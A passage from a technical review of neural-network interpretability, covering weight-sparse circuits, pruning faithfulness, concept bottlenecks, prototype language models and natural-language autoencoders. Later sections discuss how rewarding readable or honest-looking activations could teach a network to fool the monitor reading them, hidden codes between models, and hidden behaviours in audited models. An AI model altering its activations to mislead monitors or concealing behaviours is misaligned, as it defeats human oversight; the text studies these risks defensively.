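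A circuit for closing nested lists is harder to trace. The model has to choose between one closing bracket and two. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages the channel's activity over all preceding tokens. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The six channels in this explanation have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

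This explanation predicts that the model will treat a long nested list as a flat one, because two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, while two among 100 give only 0.02. When Gao and colleagues gave the complete model longer lists, it did start leaving out the second bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

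The search for a small circuit is itself a form of training, because it selects nodes by how well the resulting circuit performs. It could therefore produce a circuit that the full model never uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, posted on LessWrong in February 2026, Jacob Drori found that this happens.

Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and searched for the circuits they used for three tasks. On two of the tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The main result therefore mostly held up. But the sparse models' streams were eight to 32 times wider than the dense model's, so there were many more nodes to choose from in the search.

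One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name, as in "when leo went to the woods,", and "when" after a female name. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes got it right more than 95% of the time. The real task, continuing with "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes for a similar loss. The nonsense task needed more nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still a small number.

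Nodes could also change their function when the search removed other nodes. One node was positive for male names and near zero for female names in the complete model, but in the circuit it was near zero for male names and negative for female names. In another case, the complete model used attention to find the name in a sentence, while the circuit spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes hardly responded to anything except names.

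The most worrying test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every example used for the search, the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the right rule, or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The rules disagree if both names have the same gender. The complete model chose the right pronoun for 81% of these same-gender sentences, so it couldn't have been relying on the wrong rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used only the wrong rule and failed on nearly all the same-gender sentences.

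Layer normalisation may explain part of the problem. If many nodes in the complete model each contribute a little to the right answer, a circuit with just a few of them should produce a weak signal. But the final normalisation scales the signal back up. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values from the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scaling doesn't fully solve the problem.

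A commenter on the post suggested another cause: the search can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out. The commenter proposed letting an adversary remove whichever combination of nodes outside the circuit does the most damage. A circuit that passed this test couldn't depend on the removed nodes' effects happening to cancel out.

Drori concludes that the search method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about weight-sparse training itself. That seems right, and it isn't clear how badly the same flaws affect the original circuits. Drori fixed removed nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Drori later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuits for "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes.

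Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests, such as replacing each supposedly irrelevant activation with a value it takes on other text. The explanation for nested lists is more convincing than circuit size alone, because it correctly predicted mistakes that the full model makes. The factor of 16 will remain harder to interpret until someone repeats the comparison with a better search.

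### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to skip the search and remove a single weight from the complete model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description of a weight can predict where in ordinary text that weight matters.

Researchers set one weight to zero and found the tokens at which the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 descriptions of those tokens, each written as a short computer program. One program might check whether the current token is a digit.

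To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description was true and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They then restored it only where the description was false. The score is

score = min(share repaired where true, 1 − share repaired where false)

If the first share is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, the score is 0.9. Descriptions had to score at least 0.75 and be true of at most half of all tokens. A random description that is true half the time would score about 0.5.

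According to the paper's summary, 12 to 31% of the weights in the sparse models have one short description that works, depending on how strict the test is. The table compares results on one sample of new text with results that also had to hold up across repeated samples.

| Model | One new sample | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
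| Sparse model of stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same text. Under the stricter test, the share of weights that were interpretable was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. Part of the gap could be because a sparse model has fewer weights for its size, so each one tends to matter more. Removing one weight from a dense model often changes so little that numerical noise hides the effect.

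Using a different language model to write the descriptions also changed the percentages, by up to about 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

These descriptions can reveal more about a unit than its activations do. One unit in the Python model fires mostly on numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, and together they make the unit a general number detector. In Drori's sparse model, a unit fires on verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its weights raise its activity for those verbs, while others lower it for verbs of thought such as "believed". A list of the unit's strongest examples would show the verbs of speech but not the verbs of thought.

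A description may fail because the language for writing it is too limited. For example, one weight in the Python model helps prevent a string from closing too early. A quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, so no description based on the current token alone could work. The best such description scored −0.98, while descriptions that could also refer to the previous eight tokens reached 0.83.

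Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their method identifies when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most of the successful descriptions refer to one token or its immediate neighbours. The study therefore shows that many connections in small sparse models have simple, stable roles, but it doesn't measure how many whole units have such roles.

### The cost of zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Current chips gain their speed by multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers. If a model's nonzero weights are scattered, the chip either multiplies mostly zeros or uses its slower general-purpose circuits. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its fast circuits and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose ones.

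Training also takes extra computation because the method has to calculate updates for weights that are currently zero in order to keep choosing which weights should be nonzero. Gao and colleagues think better software could make training considerably more efficient, but they don't expect models with scattered zeros ever to match dense ones.

The original team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. The team hopes to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, from 2020, and look in them for patterns that larger dense models might share.

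### Bridges to dense models

Because a sparse model needs so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, connecting their residual streams with small modules called bridges. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

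Training rewards accurate translation between the sparse model's activations and the dense model's. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest. The sparse model therefore has to produce intermediate activations that are compatible with the dense model's after translation, as well as the same final answers.

In one experiment, the researchers found that one coordinate in a four-layer sparse model distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the sparse and dense models a string that began with a double mark, changed the coordinate to represent a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

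In these two cases, a readable coordinate in the sparse model corresponded to a direction that affected the dense model's output. The dense model's own units may still be unreadable, because the bridge can spread one sparse coordinate over many dense ones. Both models were small, and the researchers chose the coordinates by hand.

### Adding sparsity after training

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests reducing the compute needed to train sparse networks, either by extracting sparse circuits from dense models instead or by making training more efficient. Other researchers have since tried extracting circuits from larger models.

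Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of links between tokens instead of the number of weights in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They added a gate to each possible attention link and continued training an existing model, with a penalty on open gates that eased whenever the loss rose above a target. The 7-billion-parameter model OLMo kept 0.44% of its links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. Having fewer links makes it easier to trace how information moves between tokens, but it doesn't directly make the MLP units easier to interpret, because they keep all their connections.

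Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, worked on the weights themselves. They replaced a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This inserts a new set of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Each new unit reads from a few inputs, as given by A, and writes to a few outputs, as given by B.

They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, then trained the nonzero weights further. For comparison, they trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.77 million.

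| Method | Text used (tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors, without further training | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, with further training | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The model trained from scratch also had less convincing circuits. On two of four tasks, removing the supposed circuit did little or no harm, or even improved performance, whereas removing the factored model's circuits hurt performance on all four. But this was a weak test of Gao and colleagues' approach, because the limit of 26.77 million is nearly a third of the number of weights in GPT-2's own matrices, and Yan and colleagues didn't limit activations.

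The factored model also benefited greatly from GPT-2's original training, and the 20.6 million tokens don't include the text used for that. Still, the method needs little further training, which is an advantage for anyone who already has a dense model. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its matrices.

It is less clear that people can interpret the new units. Yan and colleagues inspected six from a circuit that compares numbers and found that four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, but they caution against assuming that every unit is monosemantic. The factoring added these units, so even if they are interpretable, the original model's units are no easier to interpret than before.

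## Could developers train for interpretable units on purpose?

Most interpretability research tries to explain a network after someone has trained it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, contrast this with models that are transparent by design, such as decision trees. The case for designing the units of a large neural network to be transparent rests on four claims:

1. Networks of equal ability can differ in how readable their units are.
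2. Training can select the readable ones.
3. The cost is bearable in a large model.
4. Readable units help people understand or check a model.

The first claim has good support. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks reached nearly the same error with very different numbers of monosemantic units. The Sparse Transformer's units were much easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss.

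In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, a network he had helped to study for *Zoom In*. Almost no unit in its last layer had been easy to interpret. He trained new versions with the same size and training data, but with ordinary architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. The essay is informal, and the improvements may also have made the network better at its task, so the comparison doesn't hold ability fixed. Still, it suggests that size and data alone don't determine how interpretable a network's units are.

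Nobody had chosen those improvements to make units readable. Training for readability on purpose requires a way to reward it.

### Rewarding units for consistent examples

Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, added such a reward to the training objective. They started from a score that Pach and colleagues had proposed for measuring whether the images that activate a unit resemble each other:

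score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of images. aₙ is the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, measured with a separate image model.

Suppose a unit fires at full strength on two pictures of bears and one of a football match. If the bear pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the football picture, the unit scores 0.37. If the football picture activates the unit at only 0.2, the score rises to 0.67, because weak activations count for less, though they are not ignored.

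Comparing every pair is too slow for training. However, if hₙ is the image model's description of image n as a vector of length 1, then sₙₘ is the dot product of hₙ and hₘ, and

‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² = Σ aₙ² + 2 Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ

where the last sum again runs over pairs. A program can therefore get the exact score from running totals, in one pass through the images. For 65,536 images, this cut the time from 1,516 seconds to 1.2. Training then minimises

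original loss + λ(1 − average score)

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested this mainly on sparse autoencoders, in 12 combinations of image model and autoencoder. They measured each feature's purity, which is the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among those images. Purity rose in all 12 combinations. The table shows the ImageNet results for one type of autoencoder.

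| Image model | Purity without and with MonoLoss | Variance reconstructed without and with MonoLoss |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.144 → 0.462 | 0.846 → 0.840 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.233 → 0.326 | 0.846 → 0.848 |
| ViT trained on labels | 0.152 → 0.723 | 0.787 → 0.763 |

The gains are large and the autoencoders lost little accuracy. But purity is a feature's precision for one class, so a feature can score higher by firing on fewer images, and one that fires on a single image has a purity of 1. Features that match ImageNet's classes also score higher. The example images are more reassuring because they include weak activations. The images that activated one feature most strongly showed polar bears and ice with or without the new loss. Images that activated it less strongly included sport and food without the loss, but were mostly of bears with it.

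The results for a network's own units are less impressive. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues continued training two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and a CLIP model, to classify images. When they applied MonoLoss directly, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They avoided this by adding a linear layer just before the output and applying the loss to that layer instead. In one comparison of units with the same rank, the unit trained with MonoLoss fired on 73 images, while the unit trained without it fired on 2,837.

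This leaves most of the network as hard to interpret as before, because the loss does not apply to the layers that do most of the recognition. Adding the loss did little harm to accuracy. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.34% to 80.93% at the strongest setting and fell very slightly at the three weaker ones, but a gain at only one setting could easily be noise.

### Choosing the concepts in advance

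A developer can also decide before training what each unit should mean. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues did this with concept bottleneck models. For photographs of birds, the network first predicts attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, with one unit for each, and then predicts the species from those units alone. One way to train it is to minimise

species error + λ × attribute error

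If the network gets a bird's wing colour wrong, a person can correct the value of the wing-colour unit and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks at identifying birds and grading knee X-rays.

However, a unit can predict its attribute perfectly and still carry other information. Suppose two equally common species have red wings, and the network has only a red-wing unit to tell them apart. If the unit can only be 0 or 1, the network identifies the species correctly half the time. If the unit can take any value in between, training can set it to 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other. The network can then identify both species correctly, and the unit still looks like a perfect detector of red wings.

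Researchers call this leakage. Attribute accuracy can't reveal it, but testing whether the unit's exact value predicts the species among red-winged birds can. In this example, rounding the value to 0 or 1 removes the extra information and the accuracy gained from it. Some of the competitive accuracy of concept bottlenecks may therefore come from units that encode more than the attributes they are named for.

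Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen and colleagues also introduced in 2020, changes the axes of a layer inside the network. Whitening makes a layer's coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Rotating the whitened activity preserves both properties, so the method can use a rotation that aligns a separate axis with the activity produced by example images of each concept. Chen and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy.

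The trouble is that real concepts are often correlated. If beds and pillows have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, two uncorrelated axes can't both follow them exactly. The best pair of axes has an average correlation of 0.89 with the two concepts:

(√1.8 + √0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.89

So the "pillow" axis has to ignore part of what makes something a pillow, or respond to something else as well.

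### Prototypes in a language model

Concept bottlenecks need a list of concepts and labelled examples of each, which would be hard to provide for everything a language model reads. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, let training find the concepts instead. Their model, PRISM, is an ordinary transformer until its last step, where it splits the final activity for each token into parts:

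z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

Each p is a learned prototype, a vector that training keeps close to the activity for some group of real tokens. The few prototypes most similar to z have a positive strength a, and the rest have a strength of zero. The residual r is whatever the prototypes leave out. Multiplying each part by the output matrix gives its contribution to the score of every possible next token.

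Since r is the remainder, the parts always add up to z, so splitting z doesn't change the prediction. The prototypes influence the model only through training, which penalises a large r. This probably helps explain why accuracy fell little, if at all. In models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests was either higher than that of matched ordinary models or at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

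PRISM also gives more evidence that models can perform equally well but differ in how interpretable their units are. In small models trained on children's stories, Ley and colleagues varied the number of prototypes, how many could be active, and how strongly training tied them to real tokens. These choices could make the prototypes much more specific with little change in loss. Adding prototypes to a finished model also worked, but training everything together from scratch produced the clearest ones.

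A prototype is easier to inspect than a typical direction because it comes with real examples and a fixed effect on the output. Suppressing one can remove an unwanted behaviour without further training. But another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, names each prototype after training and could get the name wrong. The residual also carries anything the prototypes miss, much as a leaky unit carries information beyond its concept. Training also puts no direct pressure on the MLP units in the rest of the transformer to be interpretable.

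### Whether monosemantic units help or hurt performance

If readable units also made models better, developers would have a reason beyond interpretability to want them. Wang and colleagues argued that reducing monosemanticity improves a model, based partly on comparisons between models of different sizes. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* and recommended encouraging it.

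The evidence from model sizes uses a proxy, because nobody can inspect every unit. The proxy is a unit's bias multiplied by the length of its incoming weight vector. In a simplified model, units that carry more features need a more negative product to filter out interference. Yan and colleagues point out that the proxy doesn't change consistently with model size. Pythia-410M appears more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B appears less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B.

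This undermines Wang and colleagues' argument, but the proxy is doubtful in any case. The monosemantic units in Jermyn and colleagues' networks had moderately negative biases, so the proxy could misclassify them as polysemantic.

Yan and colleagues' own argument comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. For Llama models, whose MLP layers have no biases, they used a different proxy: 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for two different texts. It rose after DPO. They then added a small penalty on correlated activity,

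‖zzᵀ − I‖²

which is zero when the normalised activations in z are completely uncorrelated. GPT-3.5 judged whether the resulting models' responses met the criteria for each task.

| Model and method | Toxicity | Reframing negative thoughts | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 44.0% | 45.6% | 11.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO with penalty | 56.0% | 53.3% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 56.0% | 78.3% | 13.3% |
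| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO with penalty | 57.0% | 84.2% | 17.8% |

The penalty seems to have helped, but it isn't clear that monosemantic units were the reason. In both the clean and the mixed code for cats and cars, a cat and a car produce activations with a cosine similarity of 0, so the proxy has the same value for a layer of monosemantic units and a rotated version of it. Rotating the activations also leaves the penalty unchanged.

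Other results are mixed. Rewarding class selectivity made image classifiers worse, and in Zimmermann and colleagues' survey of 835 models, the more accurate ones tended to have less interpretable units. In Cammarata's retrained networks, though, changes meant to improve learning also made units easier to interpret. Whether monosemanticity helps probably depends on how a developer obtains it and how much capacity the network has.

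The extra computation needed for interpretability varies just as much. MonoLoss added about 4% to the time needed to train an autoencoder, whereas the Sparse Transformer needed a much wider network and weight-sparse models need far more computation. Methods that add little computation tend to change one layer near the output, while those that add a lot change the whole network. SoLU is an exception because it changed every MLP layer with little added computation, but its gain was smallest in its largest model. So the claim that developers could make a frontier model's units interpretable with a practical amount of computation remains mostly untested.

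### When units pass the test but the network stays hard to read

A unit's interpretability score can improve without the network becoming easier to understand, because the computation can move where the score doesn't measure it. Several of these methods allowed this. SoLU let features through as small activations that a later step enlarged, concept bottlenecks can carry hidden information in their exact values, and computation can move into PRISM's residual. The overfitting in MonoLoss is a simpler case of a network finding an easy way to score well.

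For this reason, Cammarata warns against optimising a "cleanliness" score directly. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) raises a related concern about safety audits. If developers rewarded a model for having activations that read well, a reassuring reading would no longer be good evidence about the model.

This objection is strongest against methods that reward a score. A hard limit on the number of active units is harder to get around, since the other units are exactly zero and carry no information. A network can still use combinations of the active units, but researchers can look for that, as Leavitt and Morcos did when they penalised class selectivity. The same kind of search could check whether a method that makes units readable has moved the unreadable computation into other layers or directions.

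The risk also depends on what developers reward. Training every unit to respond to one kind of thing doesn't determine which things the network represents. Rewarding activations that look honest is riskier, because it can train the network to change the activations a monitor reads in exactly the cases where the monitor matters.

### Concepts that don't match the network's

Another objection is that the concepts people would choose may not be the ones a network needs. Cammarata describes a unit in a language model that first detected "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this pattern recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most apparent polysemanticity. A developer who had assigned the unit to one of those strings would have counted the others as errors, even though the connection between them is easy to follow.

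*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that looks even stranger from its inputs. The unit adds "John" to the output, both for facts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for facts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone listing useful concepts in advance would be unlikely to include this one. The unit's automatic description doesn't mention John, because it covers only what activates the unit.

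MonoLoss doesn't need a fixed list of concepts, but it relies on another model to measure how similar images are. Pictures of cars, bicycles and wagons look fairly different overall, so a good wheel detector could get a low score. Methods that only limit how many units fire, or how many connections they have, leave the choice of concepts to training. They fit the network better as a result, but someone still has to work out afterwards what each unit means.

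### What people can do with readable units

The most direct evidence that readable units are useful comes from models that nobody trained to have them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on any labelled examples. These units generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

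These results support the claim that readable units help people check a model, but they also weaken the case for deliberately training for such units, because ordinary training seems to have produced enough of them to be useful. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, counting each unit's positive and negative activations separately. The companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that units in language models are sparse and predictable, and can be described concisely.

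Cammarata says the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job, so they aren't comparable with the much lower figures from earlier studies. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) draws attention to which prompts researchers use. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in untested situations, where a unit that is predictable on ordinary text may not be.

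The reply also cites a finding by Tigges and colleagues that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by 2.9%. This small increase doesn't necessarily mean a small drop in the model's ability, since halving the number of MLP units in Korznikov and colleagues' small models raised the loss by about as much.

Even a model in which every unit was readable could be hard to understand as a whole. In Arora and colleagues' Llama circuits, the connections were harder to interpret than the units. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. They regard this as good news, because these units generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can follow what each contributes. That helps with one fact at a time, but ruling out a dangerous behaviour is harder because it requires knowing what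 all the units could do together on inputs nobody has tried.

### Explaining activity after training

Developers who don't want to change how they train a model can try to explain its activity afterwards. Sparse autoencoders were the leading way to do this for several years, but they only approximate the model. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that a model with one layer's activity replaced by the autoencoder's version typically predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda replied that converting a loss in prediction quality into an amount of computation is difficult because the result depends on the choice of scaling curve, but he agreed with the general point.

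Autoencoders can also miss features unpredictably, and someone still has to interpret the ones they find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these problems as a reason to look for tools whose output people can read directly.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool from two language models. One receives the activity at a single token and layer of the model under study and writes a description. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards both for making

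‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible, where h is the real activity and ĥ the reconstruction. The descriptions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in activity.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries and then penalised the writer for drifting too far. To check for such a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse.

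False statements are a bigger problem. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

The method has still led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The team therefore looked for faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

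They also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model uses. When the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. At sufficient strength, this changed the rhyme about half the time.

In another test, automated auditors looked for the cause of misbehaviour that had been deliberately trained into a model. Auditors with the new tool did better than those without it, though Dubach notes that they succeeded only 12–15% of the time.

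Unlike training for readable units, this approach works on an existing model and doesn't reduce its performance. It describes a whole layer's activity at once, so the features don't need to line up with units. But the explanation is generated by another large model, so it can be false, whereas a unit's activation is a real part of the computation.

### What each side would count as success

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has largely moved on after years of trying to break networks down into interpretable components and explain how they interact. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is going well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translation tools, although the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. Newer models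 also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and several have behaved badly in ways that someone needs to explain quickly. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, and it wanted to measure progress by results.

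Both teams would count a monitor that reliably caught a model covering up its actions as a success, even if nobody could say what any single unit did. Gao and colleagues have a different goal for their weight-sparse models. They would count it as progress to understand a model about as capable as GPT-3, starting from its individual connections, even if nobody used that model for anything else. Cammarata hopes researchers can reach this kind of understanding by studying the units of ordinary models directly, without training models specially for it.

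Developers could test whether readable units help auditors find harmful behaviours. They would train one model for readable units and another in the ordinary way, with the same amount of compute, and hide the same harmful behaviours in both. Auditors would then search for these behaviours, using units in the first model and the best available tools in the second. If they found more in the readable model, developers would have a reason to accept somewhat worse performance. Otherwise, that loss would be hard to justify on safety grounds, even if the units were clear.
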